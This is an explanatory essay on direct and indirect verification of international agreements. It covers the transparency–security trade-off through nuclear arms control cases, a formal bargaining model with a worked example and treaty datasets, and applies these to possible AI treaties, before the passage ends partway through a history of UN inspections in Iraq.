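# Direct and indirect verification of international agreements, and why verifiers and provers prefer different arrangements

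## What direct and indirect verification are

Verification is how each party to an international agreement finds out whether the others are keeping it. Governments have mostly used it in arms control. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts more than fifty years of practice and over a dozen nuclear agreements that required it. States also need it whenever they agree to limit something else they could continue in secret, such as making chemical weapons or, in recent proposals, training powerful AI systems.

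Suppose that state A promises state B to keep no more than 100 missiles of a certain type. B, the verifier, wants to know whether A keeps the promise, and A, the prover, has to show that it does. A state that complies usually wants the others to believe it, because they will not keep their side of the agreement for long if they suspect it of cheating. Often B accepts the same limit in return, and then each state is both prover and verifier, as the United States and the Soviet Union were when they inspected each other's missiles. Many arms treaties are reciprocal in this way, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and puts no such duty on the five states that it recognises as nuclear powers.

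*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a long study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, defines verification as direct when a state or a central international institution itself examines another state's conduct in detail. Verification is indirect when a further layer of regulation, usually a domestic one, stands in between. B verifies directly if it sends its own inspectors to count A's missiles, or has an international inspectorate count them for both states. It verifies indirectly if it relies on a body inside A, perhaps an audit office, to do the counting, and checks only that the office has the powers and staff for the job and does it honestly. The office is then called the intermediary.

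An international body can verify directly or indirectly. According to a footnote to the definition, this depends on whether the body has immediate access to the people, equipment and activities it needs to see to judge compliance. IAEA inspectors who measure uranium in a storage vault verify directly, even though states created the agency. An organisation that relies on what domestic regulators tell it verifies indirectly. Peer certification, in which states send groups of experts to examine each other, is harder to classify. Members of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the international body against money laundering, do this in their mutual evaluations. The experts come in person, but they mainly examine a system of law and supervision, so their work is closer to indirect verification.

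Harack and colleagues write that verifiers are likely to want direct verification because it gives them more reliable information, while provers are likely to prefer indirect verification because it can let them shield their most valued secrets behind information barriers. They do not test this claim against cases or derive it from a model, and support it only by citing a section of an earlier proposal that some of them wrote. Their later chapters assume direct verification, but they note that this is not a stance on which is better.

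That is weak evidence for a claim that could shape much of institutional design, but the reasoning behind it is easy to understand. Any intermediary between B and the missiles can make a mistake or lie. If B sends its own people to the missiles instead, they can learn things A wants to keep secret (the transparency–security trade-off).

### Who looks, and how much gets through

An information barrier is any device, procedure or rule that lets the answer to an agreed question through and holds back everything else. Harack and colleagues mention barriers as something that indirect verification makes possible, but barriers and intermediaries do not always go together. Using an intermediary changes who looks, while a barrier limits how much of what is observed reaches the verifier.

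In South Africa, the verifier could inspect directly, with few restrictions. In March 1993 President de Klerk announced that the country had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons. According to the US National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), the IAEA received a full history of the programme and a list of its personnel. It could inspect any relevant location and interview former managers and workers.

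A verifier can also check for itself whether the other side is complying and learn almost nothing else. Human inspectors are bad at this because they notice more than the treaty requires and remember it afterwards, as Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification*. Software is better suited to the task because both sides can read it in advance and check that it will report only the result. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated how parties could inspect code together and then run it on private data from several organisations, without any of them revealing its data to the others. The demonstration involved willing partners and no treaty, and Harack would not trust the current technology to withstand a determined attack by a great power.

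The amount of information that reaches the verifier can also vary when there is an intermediary. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an international organisation that would certify states and leave individual firms to national regulators. Each regulator would apply the agreed standards to its own AI companies, and the organisation would judge whether the state's regulation is good enough. The organisation would need to learn how well the regulator works, but the companies' technical secrets could stay within the country. Trager and colleagues consider this an advantage over an agency modelled on the IAEA, because states with leading laboratories fear that inspection would spread their technology. As precedents, FATF, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Maritime Organization all monitor whether jurisdictions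 adopt good rules and in some cases, according to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), whether they enforce them. Trager and colleagues would also let their organisation monitor firms directly for states that ask for the service, so a single institution could carry out both direct and indirect verification.

An intermediary that passes on nearly everything is harder to find. The closest real case is Euratom, the European nuclear community. Its inspectors have worked in joint teams with IAEA inspectors since 1992, according to a case study from ODI, a London research institute. The example is imperfect because the IAEA inspectors on these teams also inspect sites directly. A domestic regulator that sent the verifier a copy of its whole inspection file would be a purer example.

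| | Everything gets through | Only an agreed answer gets through |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier looks | IAEA inspectors in South Africa in 1993, with access to any relevant site, records and staff | Code that both sides have inspected runs on private data and returns only the result (the OpenMined demonstration) |
| An intermediary looks | Euratom inspectors at European nuclear plants, with IAEA inspectors beside them (an approximate fit) | A national regulator examines AI firms, and an international body certifies the state |

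The upper right-hand cell is the most relevant to the disagreement between verifiers and provers. There the verifier gets the direct look it wants and the prover keeps its secrets, provided both trust the barrier. The design that Harack and colleagues propose for data centres belongs in this cell, so their own study contains an exception to the pairing of barriers with intermediaries.

Verification is "indirect" when the verifier relies on a domestic regulator, not when she draws inferences from a proxy measurement. An inspector who reads a data centre's electricity meter herself to estimate how much computing goes on there is verifying directly, although her evidence is weak. Harack and colleagues use "proxy" for both domestic regulators and noisy measurements such as power draw. The National Academies use a separate pair of terms for the strength of evidence. They call an undeclared warhead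 that inspectors find "direct" evidence of a violation, and inconsistent production records "circumstantial" evidence.

### Monitoring with and without the other side's help

Unilateral monitoring is when a state gathers information about another without its cooperation, through satellites, intercepted signals or spies. Cooperative verification needs the prover to take part, by opening a site or handing over records. How much cooperation an agreement needs depends on how visible the activity is from outside. Harack and colleagues note that the naval treaties of the early twentieth century did without cooperative verification, since governments thought it impossible to hide the building of a fleet. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites, and presumably spies, to track each other's weapons under some of their nuclear treaties. Other treaties, as Baker describes, added formal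 reports on the number, type and location of the weapons and visits to check them.

A treaty can protect even unilateral monitoring. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, committed each party to use its "national technical means", the diplomatic term for satellites and other remote sensing, and not to interfere with the other's. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that borrows this wording, cites similar language in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 and the New START treaty of 2010. Such a provision commits a party to let the other side watch from a distance, but does not require it to admit inspectors.

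Satellites are poor at detecting small objects and at revealing the purpose of activities that look the same from outside. A large data centre is easy to see from orbit, but the calculations that run in it are not. Harack and colleagues conclude that unilateral monitoring alone cannot reliably verify rules about AI.

### Declared and undeclared activity

Cooperative verification usually starts with a declaration, the prover's formal statement of what it has and where. In the missile example, A gives B a list of 100 missiles at ten bases, and B's inspectors visit the bases to check the list. If the list is accurate, a limited number of visits will show it, but no number of visits to those ten bases will show that there is no 101st missile somewhere else. IAEA training slides call these two properties "correctness" and "completeness". A correct declaration gives assurance that the state has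 not diverted declared material, and a complete one gives assurance that no undeclared material or activity exists.

Proving that something exists differs from proving that it doesn't, in logic as well as effort. A single example is enough to prove that something exists, and Harack and colleagues remark that a state can prove it has nuclear weapons by setting one off. Proving that something doesn't exist requires ruling out every place where it could be.

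Nuclear weapons could be hidden in very many places. A National Academies study judged that inspectors could verify declared stocks at declared sites with high confidence, and that clandestine stocks were the largest challenge. Purpose-built storage bunkers are easy to spot in satellite photographs, but a country that was cheating would choose an ordinary warehouse, and a building the size of a house could hold hundreds of weapons. Detectors can pick up the weapons' radiation only from 100 metres away or less, and the radiation is easy to shield. The study said the chance of finding such a store by satellite and similar means was probably low. It considered human informants the surest way to find one, and discussed laws that would require citizens to report violations to an international commission and protect those who did.

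Inspectors who cannot search everywhere can still audit. The number of warheads in stock should equal the number assembled minus the number taken apart or exploded in tests. For uranium the sums are stricter, because an enrichment plant only sorts the metal into a richer and a poorer part. Let F be the mass of uranium that goes in, P the mass of enriched product and W the mass of depleted uranium left over, and let f, p and w be the share of the fissile isotope uranium-235 in each. Then, apart from errors of measurement,

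F = P + W and fF = pP + wW.

In a worked example from the National Academies, an enrichment plant takes in 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium containing 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235. It produces 4 kilograms of highly enriched uranium at 90 per cent, which contain 3.6 kilograms of the isotope, and 996 kilograms of depleted uranium at 0.35 per cent, which contain the other 3.5. If the operator hides one kilogram of the highly enriched uranium and declares three, about 0.9 kilograms of uranium-235 will be missing from the declared total. The operator can account for the missing material by claiming that the depleted uranium is richer than it is, but measurements on the storage cylinders would expose the claim as false.

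The IAEA relied on this kind of accounting in South Africa. Its inspectors easily confirmed that the declared highly enriched uranium was in storage. To check whether there had been more, they recalculated the enrichment plant's daily output from the original records. The recalculation showed substantially more uranium-235 in the depleted uranium than the official accounts had recorded, and sample measurements confirmed this. This uranium-235 had therefore gone into the waste rather than into hidden weapons material. The agency concluded that the plant's possible production matched the declaration to within 25 kilograms, roughly 5 per cent of the declared stock. A full assay of the 370 tons of depleted uranium would have narrowed the margin somewhat, but the agency thought it too expensive. The inspectors found no evidence of a hidden stock, but even with almost unlimited access they could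 not prove that none existed.

A given percentage error represents more material in a larger programme. Scientists can use traces of titanium in an old reactor's graphite to estimate how much plutonium the reactor made in its lifetime, with a reported error as low as 2 per cent. The US reactors at Hanford made 76.4 tons, and 2 per cent of that is about 1.5 tons, enough for many weapons.

Hidden activity is easier to rule out when it requires a scarce input. If the verifier knows how much of that input a state has, every unit the state accounts for leaves less for hidden use. Harack and colleagues want to apply this to the specialised chips that AI systems run on. They concede that secret chip production would make the count unreliable, though a country that spends heavily on its known factories has less money and fewer engineers for hidden ones.

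The record of nuclear inspection fits this picture. Baker reports that the IAEA's older system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although all the weapon programmes in question were discovered or ended before they produced a weapon. After Iraq's secret programme was discovered in the early 1990s, the IAEA began improving its ability to detect such activities. According to the *background papers on nuclear verification issues* from the Australian foreign ministry (DFAT), all the major treaty violations that verification has conclusively proven involved undeclared nuclear activities. This pattern may partly reflect the success of inspections at declared sites, since a government that expects inspectors to measure its declared material has good reason to cheat elsewhere.

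Indirect verification is particularly weak at detecting secret violations by the state itself. A state can show the verifier its laws, its regulator and the regulator's enforcement record, but Harack and colleagues observe that it would have great difficulty showing that it takes no hidden action contrary to those laws. A national regulator may know its own industry better than any foreign inspector and catch a firm that breaks the rules sooner, but it is badly placed to expose a secret programme run by the government that funds it.

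## Why the verifier and the prover want different arrangements

Provers often refuse to admit a verifier's own inspectors, and the verifier may conclude that they have something to hide. But in the bargaining model in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019), a state that means to keep an agreement may still turn inspectors away because of the other things they would learn. The model shows how much checking an agreement needs and how much a prover can safely allow. Although it does not distinguish between direct and indirect verification, this is enough to work out why the two sides would disagree about the arrangement.

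### The bargaining model

States A and B dispute something, such as territory. In each period A offers B a share of it, and B accepts or refuses. B also decides whether to let A monitor B ("open") or not ("closed"), and whether to invest in new weapons. An investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it succeeds, both sides know at once that B is armed, and A has to offer B more from then on.

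A can also stop bargaining and take a costly action against B, and B can cause the same conflict by refusing an offer. Coe and Vaynman use "conflict" broadly to include an invasion, limited strikes, sanctions, a covert attempt to overthrow B's government, or an arms build-up by A to match B's. Each destroys part of the value the two states could have shared.

A cannot see directly whether B has invested, but at the start of the next period it receives a signal that reveals an investment with probability τ and never gives a false positive. While B is closed, A has only satellites and spies, and τ may be low. The transparency–security trade-off enters the model through inspectors, who raise τ but may also find targets, recruit agents or notice which units are weak. A can then expect more from a conflict and B less.

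Without an agreement, B invests and stays closed. It stays closed so that A cannot exploit its openness in a conflict. Coe and Vaynman point out in their online appendix that B cannot be staying closed to hide its arming, since A already knows that B is arming.

Under an agreement, B does not arm and A rewards it with a larger share. If A catches B investing, the reward stops and each state gets only what it can obtain without the agreement. Let δ be the weight that the states give to the next period compared with the present one, so that the whole dispute is worth 1/(1 − δ). Let N be what B gets once it is armed, and let P_A and P_B be what A and B get if the agreement breaks down. The agreement then creates a surplus of S = 1/(1 − δ) − P_A − P_B. Proposition 2 states that an agreement without inspections is possible if and only if

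δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(N − P_B).

The right-hand side is B's expected gain from cheating once, the chance of success times the benefit, less the cost. The left-hand side is B's expected loss. A can offer B at most the whole surplus S as a reward, and B loses it if the attempt succeeds and becomes visible, or if it fails and A detects it. Solving for τ gives the lowest detection probability that deters cheating, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. It is higher when B can arm quickly or would gain much from arming. A state limited to a hundred nuclear weapons therefore needs less monitoring than one allowed none, because a few hidden weapons would change the balance of power less.

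If satellites and spies do not meet the requirement, B has to open. Proposition 3 then sets two conditions. One is the same inequality with the higher τ that inspections make possible. The other is

1 + δC_A(τ) − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V_B] ≤ 1/(1 − δ),

where C_A(τ) is what A can expect from a conflict while B is open, and V_B is what B gets if there is no agreement. Each state now has an open way out. A can attack while it still has the benefit of the inspections, and B can expel the inspectors and start to arm. The agreement has to be worth at least as much to each state as its way out, so the two together cannot exceed what there is to share. (The 1 is the value of the current period, which the states divide before either can leave.)

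As inspections become more intrusive, C_A(τ) rises until the inequality fails. The highest τ at which it still holds is the security requirement. Above that level, A would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. B can foresee this, so it does not accept inspections that intrusive.

The first inequality also changes if A would do better attacking an open B than returning to the situation without an agreement. P_A and P_B are then the values of a conflict in which B is open.

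In the model, if inspections reveal only whether B is arming, some agreement is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat and even if B can arm fast and A reacts slowly. With good enough detection, A would learn of the arming at once and be no worse off than without an agreement, while the agreement would save both states the cost of an arms race. Doubts about cheating therefore prevent an agreement only if the inspections that would remove them also weaken the inspected state.

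### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how the two requirements can clash. Suppose δ is 0.9, so the whole dispute is worth 10. An attempt to arm lowers B's payoff by 0.1 and succeeds one time in ten. A detects nothing without B's cooperation. Conflict is worth 4 to each state now, but once B is armed it is worth 9 to B and 0.5 to A.

Without an agreement, B keeps trying to arm, at an expected total cost of k/(1 − δ(1 − λ)) = 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. That leaves about 9.47 for A and B to share. B could get 4 by fighting, so A has to leave B 4 and keeps about 5.47. A would get only 4 from a conflict, so A tolerates B's arming.

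An agreement would save the 0.53 that B spends on arming, and this is the whole surplus. Cheating once is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × (9 − 4) = 0.35 to B. The first inequality becomes

0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 0.526 ≥ 0.35,

which holds if τ is at least about 0.71.

Suppose that inspections also help A in a conflict, so that C_A(τ) = 4 + 3τ. The second inequality becomes 4.95 + 0.9C_A(τ) ≤ 10, so C_A(τ) can be at most about 5.61, which it reaches when τ is about 0.54. A needs a detection probability of 0.71 and B can safely allow only 0.54, so they reach no agreement, although one would save them a combined 0.53.

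The result depends on B's own conflict value staying near 4 when B is open. If openness pushed that value below about 3.77, an attack by A would hurt B more, so the threat of one would deter B from cheating at a lower detection probability. An agreement would then become possible again at a τ of about 0.5.

Coe and Vaynman do not model information barriers, but their inequalities suggest what a barrier would have to achieve. Suppose a barrier halves the leak, so that C_A(τ) = 4 + 1.5τ. Even perfect detection would then raise A's conflict value only to 5.5, which is below the limit of 5.61. But a barrier also hides things that would have helped the inspectors, so it probably caps detection, and the outcome depends on how high that cap is.

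| Arrangement | Detection A needs | Detection B can safely allow | Detection the arrangement can reach | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors without a barrier | 0.71 | 0.54 | 1 | No |
| Barrier that halves the leak, good detection | 0.71 | 1 | 0.85 | Yes, from 0.71 to 0.85 |
| Barrier that halves the leak, poor detection | 0.71 | 1 | 0.6 | No |

The same reasoning should apply to an intermediary. A national regulator or outside auditor may keep secrets from A, but it can also miss violations or cover them up, which lowers τ. Coe and Vaynman discuss one such intermediary, a third party that has full access and tells A only whether B complies. This would remove the trade-off in principle, but A has to trust the third party to report violations, and B has to trust it to keep A's spies out. The United Nations inspectors in Iraq reportedly failed to keep spies out.

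### What each side gains from more openness

The paper's appendix gives a formula for the smallest reward A can offer to keep B from cheating. With the barrier that halves the leak, A gets about 5.47 and B about 4.53 when the detection probability is 0.71. If that probability rises to 0.85, A gets 5.55 and B gets 4.45, because better detection makes cheating less attractive and so lets A offer B a smaller reward.

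B gains from opening as far as 0.71, because it would get only 4 without an agreement. Any further openness leaves B worse off. At exactly 0.71, B receives the entire surplus and A is no better off than without an agreement. B therefore wants just enough openness to make the agreement work, and A wants more. A has no reason of its own to want a barrier, since the information a barrier holds back could only improve A's position. A would accept one because B would otherwise refuse to open far enough.

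This supports the claim by Harack and colleagues that verifiers tend to want direct verification and provers indirect verification, although Coe and Vaynman do not draw that conclusion. The size of the disagreement depends on who sets the terms. In the model, A makes the offers and gives B no more than necessary. If B set the terms, A would get only what it could have had without the agreement, and better detection would make no difference to either side until the leak became large.

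In a mutual agreement, each state is both verifier and prover. Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm and be monitored, and their main results hold. Each state gains from inspecting the other and may lose from being inspected, so it has to judge which effect is larger. The CIA attempted such a judgement in 1951, when it studied a possible count of American and Soviet forces. It expected the Soviet Union to gain heavily from detailed inspection of atomic research, about which Soviet intelligence knew little. In general, though, it thought the United States would learn more, because Soviet society was more closed.

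### Britain and France between the wars

Coe and Vaynman look for the trade-off in three settings: the dispute between the United States and Iraq from 1990 to 2003, the arms conferences between the world wars, and the Cold War. In the interwar conferences, the same governments negotiated over several kinds of weapons, which makes it easier to see what difference the type of weapon made.

They did agree on large warships. The naval treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 limited the ships' size, guns and total tonnage without requiring inspections, since spies or newspapers would report a new battleship long before it was finished. The British Admiralty accepted that small breaches of the tonnage limits might escape notice, but was confident it would learn of large ones. In the model's terms, τ was high enough even though every party was closed.

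Armies and air forces were harder to watch. Conscription gave a country a reserve of trained men it could call up at any time, and a factory that built commercial aircraft could switch to military ones. Inspection could have dealt with this. Allied officials had supervised Germany's disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles, and even the French, who were inclined to be strict with Germany, admitted the supervision had worked.

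France insisted on similar inspections in any agreement on land or air forces. Britain also thought them necessary for checking Germany's army, but would not accept them at home. An Admiralty memorandum of 1932 warned that inspectors might discover how far some stocks of war material had fallen, a shortage that was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know about it. The First Lord of the Admiralty called it the "bareness of the cupboard". The United States likewise worried about what Japan might learn of its defences in the Philippines. The powers never agreed on limits for land or air forces.

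Britain wanted inspections for Germany but refused them for itself, which is good evidence that a state's view of inspections depends on its role. Its motives fit the model less neatly, because B in the model worries that an enemy will exploit its weakness, while British ministers worried about losing an ally's confidence. Britain had guaranteed France's security against a German attack under the Treaty of Locarno, and ministers feared that France would stop relying on the guarantee if it saw how weak British forces were.

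Coe and Vaynman found little sign, in the conference records or in internal British and American discussions, that the powers limited offensive weapons and left defensive ones alone. Governments tended to describe the weapons they relied on most as defensive, and they could not agree on definitions.

During the Cold War, the United States usually demanded more inspection and the Soviet Union usually refused. This is weak evidence that verifiers and provers want different arrangements, because public demands are a poor guide to what a government wants. American officials sometimes proposed inspections they would not have considered safe for their own country, because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse and take the blame. The Soviet Union's choices are better evidence. In 1959 it accepted inspections in Antarctica, where they threatened none of its other military secrets, so it was not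 opposed to inspection on principle.

### Which technologies create the problem

In the model, the severity of the trade-off depends on both the activity and the state being inspected. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning such material into weapons. Production takes place at a few large plants and is hard to disguise. Making a weapon is small-scale work that can pass for the testing of ordinary explosives and might be going on at any of many military bases, so inspectors would have to enter all of them. Inspectors will find few additional secrets in a state where civilian firms run the sites and a free press already reports on the country, but they may find a great many where the army runs the sites and also protects the government from its own population.

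In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) tried to measure how technology contributes to the conflict between verifier and prover. They assessed how easily an observer can tell each technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. The verifier has to look more closely when the uses look alike, and a close look reveals more information unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widespread. Agreements should therefore be hardest to reach when both conditions hold, a combination they call the "dead zone".

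They listed 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, from firearms to cyber weapons. Some changed so much over time that they count more than once, which makes 29 episodes. For each episode, they rated both characteristics as high or low, then used treaty texts and government documents to study what happened when states negotiated.

| | Few uses | Widespread uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart | 2 episodes, such as long-range missiles from 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | 16 episodes, such as warships, aircraft and artillery: many agreements, with limited inspections or none |
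| Hard to tell apart | 6 episodes, such as nuclear technology: some agreements, with intrusive inspections or a narrow scope | 5 episodes, such as drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

The five episodes in the dead zone are cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Only biotechnology led to an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which had serious verification problems. Space technology is the most instructive because it moved into the zone. Early satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence could tell which were scientific. In 1967 the superpowers agreed not to station nuclear weapons in orbit, in a treaty with no provisions for verification. During the 1970s spacecraft became more versatile and much more common. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it. Talks on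 banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might in principle distinguish peaceful craft from weapons, but could reveal too much about other American military and civilian activities in space.

Nuclear technology is also hard to judge from outside, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. States have nevertheless accepted intrusive inspections of it. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to the technology's isolation, because inspecting a reactor reveals little about the country's tanks or aircraft. Where a technology is widespread but easy to identify, states have tended to protect their secrets by avoiding or limiting inspections. In eight episodes they relied on intelligence alone, and in others they restricted inspectors to certain ports or zones, or ended the inspections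 after a fixed time.

The pattern fits the theory well, but it rests on Vaynman and Volpe's own judgements, with only two grades for each characteristic. Five episodes is also a small sample, and the superpowers took part in many of the negotiations. Vaynman and Volpe sensibly left out technologies such as microprocessors and electricity, which would have filled the dead zone with cases where no state had much interest in a limit anyway.

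In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles with extensive inspections, and the talks failed. In the 1970s the SALT I agreement limited missile launchers without inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that satellites could already find the Soviet launch sites in 1962, but could not distinguish the military programme from the civilian one because both used the same rockets and facilities. By 1971 American intelligence could do so easily, because the civilian rockets had grown larger and the military ones stood in underground silos. In the bargaining model, better satellites and a clearer distinction between the programmes both raise τ without inspections, so the success of SALT I supports the model but does not show which change mattered more.

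Vaynman and Volpe expect artificial intelligence to fall into the dead zone, and suggest that states regulate what others do with it rather than what they possess. Their forecast depends on the assumptions that a verifier would need access to the inner workings of AI systems and that this access would reveal those workings. A working barrier would weaken the second assumption.

### What treaties contain

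Preferences should also be visible in the treaties that states have signed. In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre on nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University, held a two-day event where practitioners, researchers and students worked with its arms control data. Two of the resulting studies each examine 31 agreements. A separate analysis on the centre's website, covering 128 treaties from its database dating from 1817 to 2021, found that 40 per cent of all regulated weapons have no oversight.

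Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify* (2026), asked whether states verify more strictly when the weapons are more dangerous. They gave each agreement a score from 0 to 100 based on six features:

- the number of verification mechanisms
- how deep the inspectors' access goes
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- whether inspections happen automatically or the host can delay or refuse them
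- provisions on satellites and other national technical means
- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover.

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored on average 13.97 points more than those on low-risk weapons, but there were many exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.82, while the Open Skies Treaty, which covers observation flights, scored 36.47, above the high-risk average. The highest scores went to START I (58.69), New START (56.84) and the INF Treaty (53.74), all between Washington and Moscow, followed by the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran (48.82). Wan and colleagues think the top agreements have strict verification because of political symmetry, since two equal rivals can each demand it of the other.

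That explanation fits the first three but not the Iran deal, in which one state accepted inspections and the others did not accept them in return. The scores also depend on weights chosen by the team, which gave the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access, and less to the independence of inspectors. Users can adjust the weights in the team's online tool and see how the ranking changes.

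*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) covers 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. In bilateral agreements, the parties inspect each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms (95 per cent). In multilateral agreements, they do so in 53 per cent of mechanisms, while a body created by the treaty inspects in 26 per cent and an existing outside body in 21 per cent. These two kinds of institution account for 21 per cent of all mechanisms but 9 of the 13 challenge inspections, in which inspectors follow up a suspicion. Institutional inspectors also tend to have access to wider areas, whereas inspectors from a rival state look more closely at particular items.

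These figures suggest that states that agree to let a rival inspect them usually limit inspections to the weapons in question, as the bargaining model predicts. They are less useful for comparing direct and indirect verification, because the study has no separate category for national regulators. The study also counts mechanisms rather than agreements, so an agreement with many mechanisms carries more weight than one with few. Finally, it covers only signed agreements, which show what both sides were willing to accept rather than what each would have preferred, and it leaves out negotiations that failed because the two sides' positions were too far apart.

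Chennery and colleagues recommend that governments first inspect AI laboratories bilaterally while they build an international inspectorate. Their data are not evidence for or against inspecting laboratories bilaterally, because a government has legal powers over a company that a state does not have over a rival.

### What the model leaves out

B's losses from openness matter in the model only if they change what would happen in a conflict. But a company that loses a trade secret loses money even if no conflict ever occurs. Vaynman and Volpe treat such commercial losses as a separate cost, which grows as a technology spreads through the economy. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage against their nuclear industry. Even a government that sees no military danger may resist inspections to protect such firms, or because the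 firms press it to.

The model also treats each state as a single actor, so nobody inside B can use what the inspectors find, and nobody inside A can reject a level of monitoring that the government would accept. In fact Washington was often divided over verification, because doves would have accepted monitoring that hawks thought inadequate. Coe and Vaynman reply that such disputes would not matter without the trade-off, because the two states could adopt whatever level of monitoring the greatest sceptic demanded. That may answer A's sceptics, but it does less to answer a fear inside B that inspections will weaken the government's hold on the country. A 1963 American analysis noted that Soviet leaders were worried mainly about military targets, but also objected to having an authority on their territory that they did not control.

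Inspections are free in the model. Coe and Vaynman argue that their cost is usually negligible compared with the cost of weapons or war, though they accept that a high enough cost could prevent an agreement. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, gives more weight to the cost of frequent inspections, satellites and monitoring equipment. Even if such costs seldom prevent an agreement, they can limit how thoroughly a verifier checks, as they did with South Africa's depleted uranium.

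In her book, Vaynman also relaxes the assumption that A knows how tempted B is to cheat. She argues that states are more likely to reach agreements when political upheaval in a rival country makes them unsure of its intentions. A state that had expected cheating may now think cooperation worth a try, but only with intrusive monitoring. One that had trusted its rival may now want a formal agreement with light reporting. If she is right, a verifier's beliefs about the prover partly determine how much inspection it demands, even if the weapons and the available technology stay the same.

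Some provers want more inspection than the model predicts. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state will reveal any information that helps it, with or without an agreement, so inspections can only expose things it would rather hide. But a state cannot always make others believe what it reveals. The West German officials who worried about espionage also recognised that inspections would show Moscow that their country was not building a bomb, giving the Soviet Union less reason to attack it. An innocent state may also want inspections because the other side's intelligence is unreliable. In the model, A never receives a false alarm. If satellites or informants do sometimes raise one, B may be punished for something it did not do, and inviting inspectors may be the quickest way to show its innocence.

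## Weapons inspections in Iraq, 1991 to 2003

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations sent inspectors to Iraq with powers that few states would accept in a treaty. They could choose which sites to visit, and they reported to the Security Council without relying on any Iraqi regulator. Formally, this was almost unrestricted direct verification. The United States still invaded Iraq in 2003, largely over weapons that no longer existed.

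In April 1991, Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, and barred it from acquiring nuclear weapons. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would inspect the chemical, biological and missile programmes, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear one. Iraq had to submit declarations, but UNSCOM could also name further sites to inspect. As the Arms Control Association points out, the burden of proof lay with Iraq, and economic sanctions would be lifted only if it disarmed.

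In October 1991 Resolution 715 added long-term monitoring and confirmed UNSCOM's right to choose which sites to inspect and to fly over the country. In the Security Council's debate, one speaker, apparently Iraq's representative, called the plan "a new type of occupation". Iraq did not accept the plan until November 1993.

### What the inspectors found and missed

Iraq had practice in hiding weapons work. Its research reactors were under IAEA safeguards when Israel bombed the Osirak complex in 1981. Saddam Hussein responded by giving the nuclear programme more resources and making it secret, according to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that draws on captured recordings of his meetings. His scientists avoided foreign help that might have alerted intelligence agencies, and in 1986 they separated uranium isotopes with electromagnets. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, they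 began a crash effort to build a bomb in six months, but the war interrupted it. Mohamed ElBaradei, later head of the IAEA, compared his agency's performance to that of "a beat cop with a blindfold". American intelligence agencies had not known how far the programme had got.

After the war, Saddam let the inspectors in, but Iraq secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons and the records that could have proved their destruction. His son-in-law Hussein Kamil had persuaded him to declare only what the UN and the IAEA already knew. Saddam and Kamil expected the inspections to be short and the sanctions to end soon afterwards.

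Iraq's destruction of weapons without witnesses or paperwork turned out to be a serious mistake. UNSCOM tried to draw up a "material balance" for each type of weapon, much like the uranium accounts in South Africa. In such a balance, a bomb destroyed this way looked the same as a bomb Iraq was hiding.

The inspectors did well where they could find evidence. By mid-1991 UNSCOM had concluded that Iraq's declaration was incomplete. That September, Iraqi officials tried to stop a team from driving away with documents about the nuclear weapons work. When inspectors confronted Iraq with evidence, it admitted its plans for a centrifuge plant at Al-Furat and revealed the Al-Atheer site, where it had researched how to turn nuclear material into a weapon. It later let them destroy the eight buildings there. By UNSCOM's count, it supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000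 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agent.

UNSCOM took longer to uncover Iraq's biological weapons programme. In July 1995, after UNSCOM presented its evidence, Iraq admitted to the programme but denied putting any agent into weapons. On 7 August Hussein Kamil fled to Jordan, where he told UN inspectors and American intelligence officers about biological warheads for Scud missiles, the crash nuclear programme and a procurement network in Europe. Eleven days later, an Iraqi security officer hinted that inspectors should look at Kamil's chicken farm. In a henhouse there, Iraqi officials had left boxes of microfiches, computer disks and photographs from the weapons programmes, so that Kamil would take the blame for hiding them.

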